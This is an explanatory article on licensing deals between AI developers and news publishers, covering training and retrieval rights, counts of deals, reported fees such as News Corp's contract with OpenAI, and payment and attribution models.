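# Content licensing deals between AI developers and news publishers

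## How developers came to pay for news

A content licensing deal is a contract in which a news publisher permits an AI developer, meaning a company that builds AI models or chatbots, to use its journalism, usually in return for payment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed the first prominent deal with a news organisation in July 2023. Microsoft, Perplexity, Google, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and Apple have since signed their own.

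A contract may cover the use of articles for training, retrieval, or both. In training, a developer uses articles to build a model. In retrieval, the developer's software fetches articles when somebody asks a question, and the model uses them to answer.

### From an article to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the Bank of England raised interest rates that day. Journalism contributes to the answer at two points, one of them months before the user asks.

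A language model is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. To set the numbers, the developer gathers an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web and some of it news. Software then runs the model over this text piece by piece. At each step, the model predicts the next piece, and the software compares the prediction with the actual piece and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the correct piece would have scored higher. After many repetitions, the numbers encode grammar, style and a lot of general knowledge, which is how the chatbot can explain what a central bank is and why it might raise rates when prices climb too quickly. The model has no library of articles that the developer could consult or prune, although models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Training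 also stops at some date, so the numbers contain nothing about this afternoon's decision.

Retrieval fills that gap. The chatbot's software turns the user's question into a search query, searches an index of web pages or a publisher's feed, and picks out passages from articles published in the past few hours. It adds those passages to the model's input along with the question. The model uses them to write an answer, and the software can add links to the articles. Developers also call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval doesn't change the model itself, so the software has to fetch the articles again for the next person who asks. Unlike training, which has a lasting effect on the model, retrieval works only while the developer has access to the publisher's articles.

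A developer without a contract can get copies of articles with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them automatically. Publishers can try to limit this with robots.txt, a file in which the owner of a website lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may copy. Some developers run separate crawlers for separate purposes (OpenAI has GPTBot for training text and OAI-SearchBot for search), so a publisher can refuse one and admit the other. But compliance is voluntary, and a developer can build a crawler that ignores the file. A publisher can also set its servers to reject requests from crawlers that it recognises.

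A paywall, which withholds articles from people without a subscription, is a stronger but incomplete barrier. Some sites send the whole article to the visitor's browser and only hide it from view, and copies of paywalled stories often circulate elsewhere. A developer with a contract doesn't need to get around the paywall, because the publisher can open it or deliver its stories directly.

Copyright protects the particular words a reporter uses to tell a story, but anyone may repeat the facts. A chatbot can state the new interest rate without permission from the newspaper that reported it, but the publisher may be able to forbid copying the article. A licence is the copyright owner's permission for a use the owner could otherwise forbid, normally granted on conditions and for a fee. Whether developers need one is disputed, since American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use".

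### From scraping to contracts

Developers at first copied news without paying for it. Publishers were used to crawlers, because search engines had long depended on them. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes that earlier arrangement, in which publishers supplied information, platforms helped people find it, and some of those people visited the publishers' sites. But a chatbot that summarises an article may leave the reader with no need to visit the site, and a developer can copy text for training without sending the publisher any visitors.

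The first prominent payment went to the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. On 13 July 2023, AP and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would license part of AP's archive of news stories, according to an AP report published by Fortune, *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023). *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes the deal as a licence for training. AP was a natural first seller because it already earned most of its income by licensing its stories, and it has since sold licences to at least four more developers.

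Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Welt, Politico and Business Insider, followed on 13 December 2023 with a broader contract. Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI could train its models on the group's articles and summarise current news from them in ChatGPT, including paywalled stories, with attribution and links to the originals. OpenAI had not previously explained in detail how ChatGPT would credit news publishers.

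Two weeks later, on 27 December, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission. Jurcys and Fenwick note that the Times had earlier considered a deal with OpenAI. By the end of 2023, large publishers had examples of both selling to developers and suing them, and several later did both with different developers.

Most of those that signed in 2024 signed with OpenAI. J.S. Held's *AI Content Licensing Deals for Textual Works*, a dated list from a consulting firm, shows the pace:

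- **March:** Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa Media
- **April:** the Financial Times
- **May:** Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), News Corp, The Atlantic and Vox Media
- **June to October:** Time, Condé Nast, the Italian group GEDI and Hearst

The Financial Times contract, like Axel Springer's, covered both uses of journalism. OpenAI would train its models on the newspaper's free and paywalled articles, and ChatGPT would answer questions with summaries and links, as the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024).

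More AI developers made deals with news publishers in 2025. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* lists two at the start of the year, one for AP to supply real-time news to Google's Gemini chatbot and another between the French developer Mistral and the news agency Agence France-Presse. In May, The New York Times signed a deal with Amazon while its case against OpenAI and Microsoft continued. It was the newspaper's first deal with an AI company for its content, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). In the autumn, AP, People Inc. and USA Today Co. agreed to join a marketplace that Microsoft was building, in which AI companies would pay publishers to use their articles. Meta signed deals with seven publishers in December, including CNN and Fox News, and Google announced a paid pilot programme with a group that included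 The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post.

Some of these companies had licensed news before their 2025 deals. Digiday treats Meta's December contracts as its first with publishers, but CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025), published the day before the date Digiday gives for them, mentions an existing licence between Meta and Reuters. J.S. Held lists Microsoft deals with Reuters, Hearst and USA Today from October 2024, a year before the marketplace. More accurately, 2025 was the year when paying for news became common among the largest technology companies.

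Developers signed more deals in 2026. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list in the trade publication Press Gazette, added contracts between News Corp and Meta, between the British newspaper group Reach and Amazon, and between the Brazilian newspaper Folha and OpenAI. Folha's agreement also settled a lawsuit. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had held out longest among the major developers. Its first reported deal with a news publisher, also with AP, came to light on 4 November, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), which cites the trade magazine Adweek. On 30 November Apple announced partnerships for its new assistant, Siri AI, and named 21 publishers and broadcasters, including the BBC, CNN, The Guardian and AP.

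| Developer | Best-known news partners | First reported news deal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AP, Axel Springer, News Corp, Financial Times, The Washington Post | 2023 |
| Microsoft | Reuters, Hearst, USA Today Co., People Inc. | 2024 |
| Perplexity (AI search) | Los Angeles Times, The Independent, USA Today Co., Le Monde | 2024 |
| Meta | Reuters, CNN, Fox News, News Corp | 2025 or earlier |
| Google | AP, The Guardian, Der Spiegel, The Washington Post | 2025 |
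| Amazon | The New York Times, Condé Nast, Hearst, Reach | 2025 |
| Mistral | Agence France-Presse | 2025 |
| Anthropic | AP | 2026 |
| Apple | AP, BBC, CNN, The Guardian | 2026, for Siri AI |

The date of Apple's first deals is uncertain. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Apple had already signed deals that included training rights, but gives no dates or names for them.

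Over the same years, the emphasis of deals moved from training towards retrieval. Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive who keeps a spreadsheet of public deals, counts two in 2023 that provided for attribution or live access, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that by September 2026 training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. His figures cover all kinds of content, not just news, and rest on his reading of often vague announcements. But individual cases fit the same trend, from AP's 2023 contract, which concerned an archive, to Apple's 2026 announcement, which concerns answers to users.

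### How many deals there are

OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study*, published in August 2026, gives the most direct count of news deals. It lists 91 confirmed agreements between AI companies and news publishers up to 28 July, matched to 314 web domains. PressRanger compiled the list from public sources, and both companies sell marketing and public-relations tools.

Kelly's spreadsheet also listed 91 deals in June 2026, according to Media and the Machine's newsletter post *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). The match is a coincidence, since Kelly includes music, images, Reddit and Wikipedia, and only 48 of the 91 entries were for news or journalism. By September the total had reached 99, with Yelp's business reviews among the additions. Jurcys and Fenwick, who include every kind of rightsholder, put the number at about 280 in April 2026. Their footnote appears to cite a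 web post dated February 2025, so the date of the count is unclear. Their figure is close to the 274 agreements that a study for the British recorded-music industry found across the creative sector by early 2026, as reported in Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*.

PressRanger's 91 and Kelly's 48 both refer to news and fall within about two months of each other, so scope does not explain the whole difference. Much of it probably comes from what each compiler counts as one deal. A publishing group may own dozens of titles, and a single announcement may cover many groups. The tracker *Platforms and Publishers* (2025) listed 100 AI deals in February 2025 but 704 news brands within its licensing and revenue-sharing agreements. ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search engine, announced in June 2025 that it had signed more than 500 publishers,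 which one compiler could count as one deal and another as more than 500. Simon (2024), in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*, gave a figure of at least 26 publishers, "depending on how you count".

Compilers of deal lists also have to decide what counts as a licence. Tobitt points out that Google did not mention licensing in its December 2025 announcement and presented the payments as an extension of existing commercial partnerships with publishers. Kelly's list goes back to an earlier agreement between Google and The New York Times, but Axios called the Amazon contract the newspaper's first with an AI company for its content. J.S. Held includes OpenAI's July 2023 agreement with the American Journalism Project, which supports local publishers but does not publish news itself.

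All of these lists leave out contracts that the parties keep private. The Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners, warns on its *AI Licensing* page that many agreements are confidential and therefore missing from its list. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. Applied to Kelly's 91, that would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private deals across all types of content. Cangilla's ratio is a guess with no published data behind it, and nobody has shown that it holds for news.

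A reasonable base count of public news deals is 91, but it is out of date because PressRanger stopped collecting evidence before the Anthropic and Apple announcements. Adding AP's contract with Anthropic and one deal for each of the 21 companies that Apple named brings the total to 113, not counting any other agreements since July.

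## What each side gets from a contract

AI developers and publishers announce which titles and AI products a deal covers but keep most of the terms secret. Some companies have told investors a little more, and reporters have learned other terms from unnamed sources and a leaked sales presentation.

### Permission to train and permission to answer

Axel Springer's 2023 contract with OpenAI lets OpenAI use its articles both to train models and to answer ChatGPT users' questions, according to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023). OpenAI seems to pay for the two uses separately. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, an undated guide that draws on 44 deals, cites a Financial Times report of a one-off payment for training and a larger fee under an annual licence. The split fits how developers use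 news, since OpenAI needs an archive only once for training but needs new articles every day for ChatGPT's answers.

A contract may allow training on the archive, on articles published during the contract, or on both. The academic publisher Wiley told investors about a narrow deal, in which it granted access to previously published books, specifically for training, for a single payment. News publishers have often been vaguer. In OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the companies said that OpenAI would receive current and archived articles and could display them in answers and use them "to enhance its products". They did not mention training, but Media and the Machine lists News Corp among the companies that have confirmed it.

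It is unclear whether The Washington Post's contract with OpenAI covers training. When the two companies announced it in April 2025, they said ChatGPT would show summaries, quotations and links in response to relevant questions. Digiday noted that they did not mention training. OpenAI may well have bought only the right to use the articles in answers, but it could also have bought training rights without announcing them. Le Monde's contract with Perplexity is clearer because it excludes training.

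Some contracts name particular products. The New York Times allowed Amazon to train its own models on Times journalism and to use summaries and short excerpts of news stories and recipes in products such as Alexa speakers. In July 2025 Condé Nast and Hearst licensed their articles to Amazon for Rufus, a shopping assistant. A publisher that limits a licence to one product can charge again if the developer wants to use the articles in another product.

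Publishers can also hold back part of what they own. News Corp gave OpenAI access to its newspapers and news sites but not to its other businesses, which include the book publisher HarperCollins and Factiva, a database of articles from about 30,000 sources. Other publishers own much of the material in Factiva, so News Corp may not have had the right to license it for AI.

### What users see and how the articles arrive

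Display rights set how much of a retrieved article a chatbot may show the user. The announced terms range from short excerpts, in the Times's contract with Amazon, to the "extended summaries" of Guardian articles that OpenAI (2025) promised to ChatGPT users. The difference matters to publishers because someone who has read a long summary has less reason to open the article. Details such as how long an "extended" summary may be are generally not made public.

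Many contracts, including Axel Springer's, also provide for attribution and links. Media and the Machine points out that giving credit is simple when an answer draws on one article but harder when the model combines several. Some recent contracts add the publisher's logo.

Axel Springer's contract included access to paywalled text, which may since have come to give publishers more bargaining power. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that unsealed material from The New York Times's case against OpenAI could help publishers in licensing talks.

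Developers also want articles quickly and in a form their software can read. A publisher can hand over its archive as files and supply new articles through a live feed or an API, a connection that lets the developer's software request them directly. Agence France-Presse, for example, gives Mistral's chatbot access to its daily output of 2,300 stories in six languages.

The law professor Matthew Sag argues that developers in several AI deals are paying more for reliable access and retrieval than for permission to train. Reddit, for example, sells developers access to its users' posts although it doesn't own the copyright in them, so it couldn't sue for infringement. Its contracts are good evidence that developers will pay for access alone, but weaker evidence about news, because publishers own the copyright in most of their articles and a developer may be paying them for access, permission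 or both.

### Placement in answers

A publisher would also benefit if a developer agreed to show its articles more prominently than rival publishers' articles. In 2024 the trade magazine Adweek obtained a presentation for the "Preferred Publisher Program", which OpenAI offered to selected publishers. The Decoder reports that the program included more prominent display in ChatGPT, and that OpenAI would get current articles and archives for training in return. The display features included a link that showed the publisher's brand when the user pointed at it, and a box with a quotation and a link, according to GPP's *AI content deals*.

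According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI's Strategy for Publisher Partnerships Unveiled in Leaked Deck*, the presentation also described two payments to publishers, a "guaranteed value" for access to their archives and a "variable value" that depended on how many users engaged with their articles. Swipe Insight also lists "priority placement" among the benefits. OpenAI responded that Adweek's report contained "mischaracterizations and outdated information", according to TechYes' *From ChatGPT to Gemini*.

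The leak is evidence of what OpenAI offered, or at least considered offering, in 2024. It doesn't show that any signed contract gave a publisher priority, and OpenAI promised none when it announced its deals with Axel Springer and News Corp. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* that news pages from OpenAI's partners did receive 48 percent more ChatGPT citations than other publishers' pages in June 2026, but the contracts may not be the cause.

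### Google's pilot programmes

Google has offered prominence more openly. Its paid pilot, announced in December 2025, promotes publishers in AI-written overviews of articles in Google News and the Gemini chatbot, according to The Information. Google is also testing audio briefings with the same publishers, and it promised attribution and links in both the overviews and the briefings.

In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Google's announcement of the pilot, Stein and Zaidi (2025) call it a "commercial partnership program" and write that Google's commercial partnerships pay for "extended display rights" and for delivery methods such as APIs. Avoiding the word "licence" may help Google in court. A publisher in the pilot still gets money for letting Google use its articles in AI products, which most people would call a content deal.

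Google may be acquiring much more than display rights. In June 2026 The Information, citing one unnamed source, reported that Google was asking publishers in the pilot for broad rights that could include AI training. *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Google planned to end the scheme that pays publishers an annual fee for appearing in Google News, so publishers that declined to join the pilot would eventually lose that fee. A Google spokesperson described the pilot as a way to explore how AI could attract more engaged audiences.

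Google's News AI pilot has since grown to 400 publications, according to its *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) calls the programme licensing and reports that Google pays for the delivery and use of articles "to develop new AI features". Developing a feature could mean training a model or only testing how summaries look on a page.

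Google's separate "AI contribution pilot" covers news and other websites. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google pays when it judges that a site's content has contributed significantly to an AI answer. About 100 digital publishers receive such payments, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Participants can leave at any time, which gives them more freedom than a multi-year contract but no assurance that the payments will last.

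### Software, data and other benefits

Some publishers take part of their payment in the developer's products. The Wall Street Journal reported that News Corp's compensation from OpenAI included credits for using OpenAI technology as well as cash. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they are worth the full amount to News Corp only if it would have bought the technology anyway.

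OpenAI's partners also commonly adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's chatbot for large organisations. The Guardian planned to use it to develop products for readers and for its business operations. According to OpenAI, LVMH's media division, which owns the French newspapers Les Echos and Le Parisien, signed an agreement in November 2026 that includes ChatGPT Enterprise and other tools for its staff. It is often unclear whether a publisher gets this software free, at a discount or at the normal price. If the publisher pays the normal price, the agreement is partly a software sale, and some of the licence fee goes back to OpenAI.

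Publishers can also get technical help and early access to new models. OpenAI agreed to support AI projects that Axel Springer had already built on OpenAI's technology. Media and the Machine describes developers and publishers testing tools together and building custom ones for newsrooms. OpenAI also helped Axios pay for four local newsrooms. Publishers can help developers too, as when News Corp agreed to share its journalistic expertise with OpenAI.

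Publishers also want data about how developers use their articles. If a user asks a chatbot for the best diet for heart health and the answer draws on an article from Health.com, the site's owner would like to know what the user asked, which article the software retrieved and whether the answer included a link. With these records, a publisher can check that it is getting the credit and payment it agreed to, and argue for a higher price when the contract is up for renewal. Some publishers in large deals require a dashboard that shows usage as it happens, according to Media and the Machine. Google gives far less information to participants in its AI contribution pilot, who see a monthly payment but no explanation of how Google calculated it.

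OpenAI's partners do not receive a share of its advertising revenue. Press Gazette reports that Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, replied "Not at this point" when asked about sharing revenue from advertisements in ChatGPT.

### Exclusivity, length and renewal

A publisher can usually sell the same articles to several developers. Media and the Machine found non-exclusive terms in contracts with AP and Axel Springer, among others, and The Atlantic can license its articles to other AI companies through ProRata. A developer can't use a non-exclusive contract to keep a newspaper's articles out of a competitor's chatbot.

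AP took a risk by selling first, since it had no earlier price to compare with. It reportedly protected itself with a clause that lets it "reset" its contract with OpenAI if another publisher gets better terms.

Contracts that allow retrieval usually run for several years. AP's contract with OpenAI had a term of two years, Axel Springer's and Axios's had three, and News Corp's had five. When a contract ends, the publisher can close the feed and withdraw permission to show summaries, but it can't easily undo training. OpenAI, Axel Springer and News Corp did not say in their announcements whether OpenAI must delete its copies at the end or stop using models trained on them.

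The earliest contracts have reached or are nearing the end of their original terms. AP's two-year contract would have run out around July 2025, and it is not publicly clear whether the agency renewed it, renegotiated it or let it lapse. Axel Springer's three-year contract would end around 13 December 2026 if it began on the day it was announced.

Future (2026), the British publisher of PC Gamer and other specialist titles, announced on 3 December that it was renewing its 2024 contract with OpenAI and would continue to supply articles to ChatGPT. Kerr (2026) reports in *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership* that Future will also give ChatGPT Enterprise to its whole organisation. Future was cutting jobs at the time and had just reported an annual loss of £202.2 million, so it may not have been in a strong position to refuse. One confirmed renewal is too little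 to show how most of OpenAI's early partners will fare.

Others may face a harder market. Pachal (2026) writes in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that large agreements seem to be slowing down. One publishing executive said at a meeting in London that talks with AI companies had almost stopped, and the media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Kelly was more optimistic in June, projecting 36 public deals of all kinds for 2026, up from 28 in 2024. OpenAI's agreements with French publishers and Apple's announcement, both in November, also show that some developers are still buying. Both accounts could be right if developers are signing many contracts but fewer large ones.

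### From training to retrieval

The share of deals on Kelly's list that include attribution or live access rose from 17 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2024, and in June he projected 94 percent for 2026, or 34 of 36 deals, according to Media and the Machine.

The decline in training rights is less certain. Kelly compares deals that *included* training in 2024 with deals that *emphasise* it now. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the share of deals with training rights may have fallen less than Kelly's figures suggest.

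Still, developers have good reasons to care more about retrieval. Many already have copies of old articles from years of crawling, and they argue that American law lets them train on those copies without permission. A training licence gives them legal safety and perhaps a cleaner or more complete archive. Retrieval requires new articles every day, and a retrieval contract supplies them, including paywalled ones.

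The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026), an essay on a site about academic publishing, argues that strategic budgets and investors' money paid for the early licences, and that publishers shouldn't expect them to become regular income. Its sequel, *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content, Part Two* (2026), points out that customers pay AI companies to solve particular problems. A developer can tie payments for retrieval to that income because its software uses individual articles each time a customer makes a request. The argument is probably even stronger for news than for academic work, since news goes out of date faster.

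Microsoft's marketplace charges for each use. On an earnings call, People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, called this "a la carte" and contrasted it with the company's "all you can eat" contract with OpenAI. He was happy with either arrangement.

Publishers also have reason to sell retrieval rights without training rights. They can stop supplying a chatbot if the developer underpays or fails to give credit, but they can't remove their archive from a model already trained on it. Media and the Machine reports that more publishers are withholding training rights and recommends display-only contracts.

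Kelly told The Media Copilot that he rejects the idea that developers have run out of useful text to buy, because people record more of the world every year. Press Gazette reports that Google has said deals for "specialised, non-public" content are the most likely to last. If so, publishers could still license private archives for training, but a publisher whose articles are free to read online would gain little.

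OpenAI's most recent contracts are consistent with the shift to retrieval. Its November 2026 agreement with Le Figaro covers current articles and the archive, which ChatGPT will use for summaries and excerpts with links. OpenAI did not mention training when it announced the deal. Archives are also useful for retrieval, because people ask chatbots about past events. Future's renewal and the agreement with LVMH's media division also centre on making journalism available in ChatGPT. *The Complete Guide to OpenAI Partnerships*, published by the marketing agency Foundation, counts 21 media groups among OpenAI's partners and describes most of their content as licensed for display.

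The shift is less clear among other developers. Meta's contracts of December 2025 let it incorporate articles into Llama, its family of language models. In 2026 Reach agreed to let Amazon use its journalism for the Nova model and the Alexa assistant, according to Tobitt, which could mean training, retrieval or both. Google has reportedly sought rights broad enough for training, and Apple has reportedly bought training rights outright. Nearly every new deal now includes retrieval, but training is still common enough that a publisher's not mentioning it is weak evidence that the contract excludes it.

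## How the price is set

AI developers pay publishers in three main ways. A flat fee is a fixed payment for access, regardless of how much the developer uses the articles. A usage-based payment rises with how often the articles contribute to answers. A revenue share gives the publisher a portion of what the developer earns from those answers. The best-known early contracts relied mainly on flat fees, while several newer ones base payment on usage.

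### Who bears the risk

A flat fee gives the publisher a predictable income. The developer risks paying for articles that its users rarely ask about, while the publisher may sign for five years and earn the same fee even if the chatbot's audience multiplies. Neither side has to track which articles helped with which answers.

Usage-based payment moves more risk to the publisher. A newspaper earns little if people ask chatbots about other things, or if the developer changes its software to fetch fewer articles per question. The developer's costs rise with use, but its income usually does too.

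The contract also has to define a "use". To answer one question, the software might fetch ten articles, pass four to the model and link to two. A publisher whose article was passed to the model but not linked would be paid if the contract counts articles the model receives, but not if it counts only links. The developer must record whichever event counts, and the publisher must either trust the record or negotiate a right to inspect it.

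With a revenue share, the publisher also depends on the developer's ability to make money from answers. The developer never owes more than a set portion of its income, which suits a start-up with little cash. But it has to work out how much each answer earned and how much each outlet contributed, and show publishers enough of its accounts for them to check.

| Payment method | Publisher's main risk | Developer's main risk | What the developer must measure |
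|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Use grows but the fee doesn't | Users rarely need the articles | Very little |
| Usage-based payment | Few answers use its articles | Costs grow faster than income | Each use of each article |
| Revenue share | Answers earn little money | The remaining share doesn't cover its other costs | Income from each answer and each outlet's contribution |

A contract can combine these methods. OpenAI's leaked 2024 presentation described a guaranteed payment plus a variable one, which would give a publisher a minimum income and some benefit from growth. People Inc. has spread its risk across separate contracts, with an "all you can eat" deal for OpenAI and one that charges Microsoft for each use.

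### The largest known fees

Most prices are secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73 publicly known deals for data of all kinds, 26 of them for news, and found no published amount for 57 of the 73. The known fees for news come mostly from reporters' unnamed sources, and they probably overrepresent large contracts, which attract more coverage.

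News Corp's 2024 contract with OpenAI is the largest reported. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI, WSJ Owner News Corp Strike Content Deal* put its value at more than $250 million over five years, citing people familiar with the deal. The Journal, which News Corp owns, was well placed to learn the figure. The companies would not discuss the contract's value or length, according to *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*, an AP report in The Minnesota Star Tribune.

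The $250 million includes credits for News Corp to use OpenAI's technology, but the split between cash and credits is not public. If credits made up a fifth of the total, for example, News Corp would receive about $40 million a year in cash instead of $50 million. Credits may also make a publisher dependent on the developer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2026) that switching suppliers becomes increasingly expensive for a company that builds OpenAI's technology into its own systems.

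Spread evenly over five years, the contract is worth about $50 million a year. OpenAI's payments equal roughly 0.6 percent of News Corp's revenue, which was $9.03 billion in the year to June 2026, according to News Corp's *Appendix 4E* (2026). That revenue includes property websites and book publishing, which the contract doesn't cover. The payments equal about 1.1 percent of the $4.72 billion in revenue from Dow Jones and News Media, the two divisions that publish News Corp's newspapers.

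Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026). Meta can retrieve new articles for its users and train on other material, such as archives. Both companies confirmed a multi-year deal to TheWrap (*News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*). The contract covers only American and British content, while OpenAI's also includes Australian newspapers, so if Meta pays the maximum, it will pay about as much per year as OpenAI for fewer titles. The phrase "up to" suggests that some of the money depends on conditions, which are not public.

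Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe News Corp's contract with OpenAI as exclusive and suggest that exclusivity raised the price. News Corp's later contract with Meta makes that explanation doubtful, because Meta's chatbot competes directly with ChatGPT.

These fees matter more to News Corp's profit than to its revenue, because the company has already paid for the reporting. Dow Jones and News Media together earned $802 million before interest, tax and depreciation in the year to June 2026. A full year of both contracts would be worth about $100 million, or roughly 12 percent of that. This is a high estimate, since Meta may pay less than the maximum and part of OpenAI's payment is in credits.

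News Corp doesn't report AI income separately from other licensing income, so readers can't check the reported fees against its accounts. It does cite higher content licensing revenue at both divisions. In August 2026, it told investors that it was in advanced discussions with several more companies, so its licensing income may grow.

The New York Times reportedly receives $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon, according to CJR. The contract covers the newspaper, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, Axios reports. It excludes Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, which already had a separate relationship with Amazon.

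The New York Times Company's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $2.82 billion for 2025. Amazon's fee is 0.7 to 0.9 percent of that, or 0.8 to 1.0 percent of the $2.59 billion in revenue for 2024, the last full year before the deal.

The company's accounts are consistent with the reported fee. Its licensing revenue rose by $14.4 million in 2025, largely because of agreements with digital platforms. Amazon's contract dates from the end of May, and seven months of payments at the reported rate would come to about $12 million to $15 million. But the company doesn't name Amazon when it explains the increase, and some smaller licences expired, which partly offset the new income. The company also spent $13.3 million on its generative AI lawsuits that year, less than Amazon's reported annual fee.

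| Deal | Reported annual fee | Publisher's annual revenue | Fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp–OpenAI | About $50 million on average, partly in credits | $9.03 billion (year to June 2026) | About 0.6% |
| News Corp–Meta | Up to $50 million | $9.03 billion (year to June 2026) | Up to 0.6% |
| New York Times–Amazon | $20–25 million | $2.82 billion (2025) | 0.7–0.9% |

OpenAI has offered other publishers much less. The Information reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had offered some of them between $1 million and $5 million a year to license their articles for training. Even $5 million would have been 0.2 percent of the Times's revenue that year. For a publisher with revenue of $50 million, though, $1 million would be 2 percent, a larger share than either News Corp or the Times gets from any one of these contracts. Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc., falls between these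 offers and News Corp's fee, receiving $16 million a year from OpenAI according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

### What usage-based contracts have paid

Tobitt reports that Amazon pays Reach according to use under their 2026 contract, but the rate is not public. Amazon can count uses fairly easily when its Alexa assistant fetches a Reach article to answer a question. Counting is harder if Amazon trains its Nova model on Reach's journalism, because training doesn't leave a record of which articles influenced each later answer. Amazon might instead pay for training by the amount of text it takes.

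Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, which also charges per use, was to open with a single buyer, Microsoft's own assistant Copilot, according to CJR. With only one buyer, publishers can't make developers compete for their articles, so the marketplace will probably get them better prices if other AI companies join.

The marketplace was slow to produce results. Bizz Buzz's *How Meta, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI truly compare* (2026), a summary of a Digiday analysis, reports that many of the offerings Microsoft had discussed with publishers had not fully materialised by January. Publishers with OpenAI contracts, by contrast, said the company was paying substantial fees.

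Perplexity has tried several methods. It began by sharing revenue with publishers and later signed licensing agreements with USA Today Co. and Le Monde. In October 2025, according to CJR, it set up a pool of $42.5 million for publishers as part of Comet Plus, a subscription linked to its web browser, Comet. An outlet can earn money in three ways:

- A person visits its content using Comet.
- Its content appears in the browser's AI search results.
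- Comet's AI agent uses its content to complete a task.

The whole pool is less than the most Meta could pay News Corp in a year. If Perplexity divided all of it by use, an outlet with 1 percent of the uses would receive $425,000. Because the pool is fixed, an outlet's payment would fall if its articles were used as often as before but its competitors' articles were used more.

Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity do not appear to have published the total they have paid publishers under these arrangements. A pool of $42.5 million is a commitment, and newsrooms may have received far less. The evidence for flat fees is better, since the Times's accounts show licensing revenue rising by about the expected amount.

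### Dividing the revenue from one answer

ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search engine, promises publishers half of the revenue from each answer. It divides that half among the outlets according to how much each contributed to the answer.

In a hypothetical example, an answer earns 2 cents from advertising, and publishers share half of that, or 1 cent. If the software assigns one newspaper 40 percent of the credit, the newspaper receives 0.4 cents. A million such answers would bring it $4,000.

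At that rate, the newspaper would need five billion answers a year, or almost 14 million a day, to earn the $20 million that Amazon reportedly pays the Times. Its income would also depend on numbers it doesn't control. If advertisers paid half as much, a million answers would bring in $2,000. If the software lowered the newspaper's credit from 40 to 30 percent, they would bring in $3,000 at the original advertising rate.

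The revenue from a single answer may be hard to establish. An advertisement next to an answer has a price, but a subscription covers everything a user asks. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 1,000 questions, the developer could assign 2 cents to each answer. For a subscriber who asks only 100 questions, the figure would be 20 cents, although a newspaper's article might be equally useful to both. A free answer without advertising earns nothing directly, even if it helps persuade the user to subscribe later. The contract needs a rule for each of these cases.

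### Why it is hard to credit an answer to its sources

The developer can record which articles its software retrieved, but this doesn't establish how much each one contributed to the answer. The model may not use a retrieved article, or may use facts from one article and link to another. It may also answer partly from what it learned in training. Splitting the money equally among the linked outlets is simple, but it gives the same amount to an outlet that supplied the whole explanation and one that supplied only a date.

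A more careful method is to remove an article and see how much worse the answer gets. This works poorly when outlets report the same facts, as news outlets often do. Suppose two newspapers report a rise in interest rates, and the model needs only one of the articles to answer correctly. Removing either article changes nothing, so each newspaper gets zero credit, even though removing both would make the answer wrong.

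The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this problem by adding the articles one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each adds. Whichever of the two newspapers has its article added first makes the answer possible and gets all the credit for that order, while the second adds nothing. Each newspaper comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

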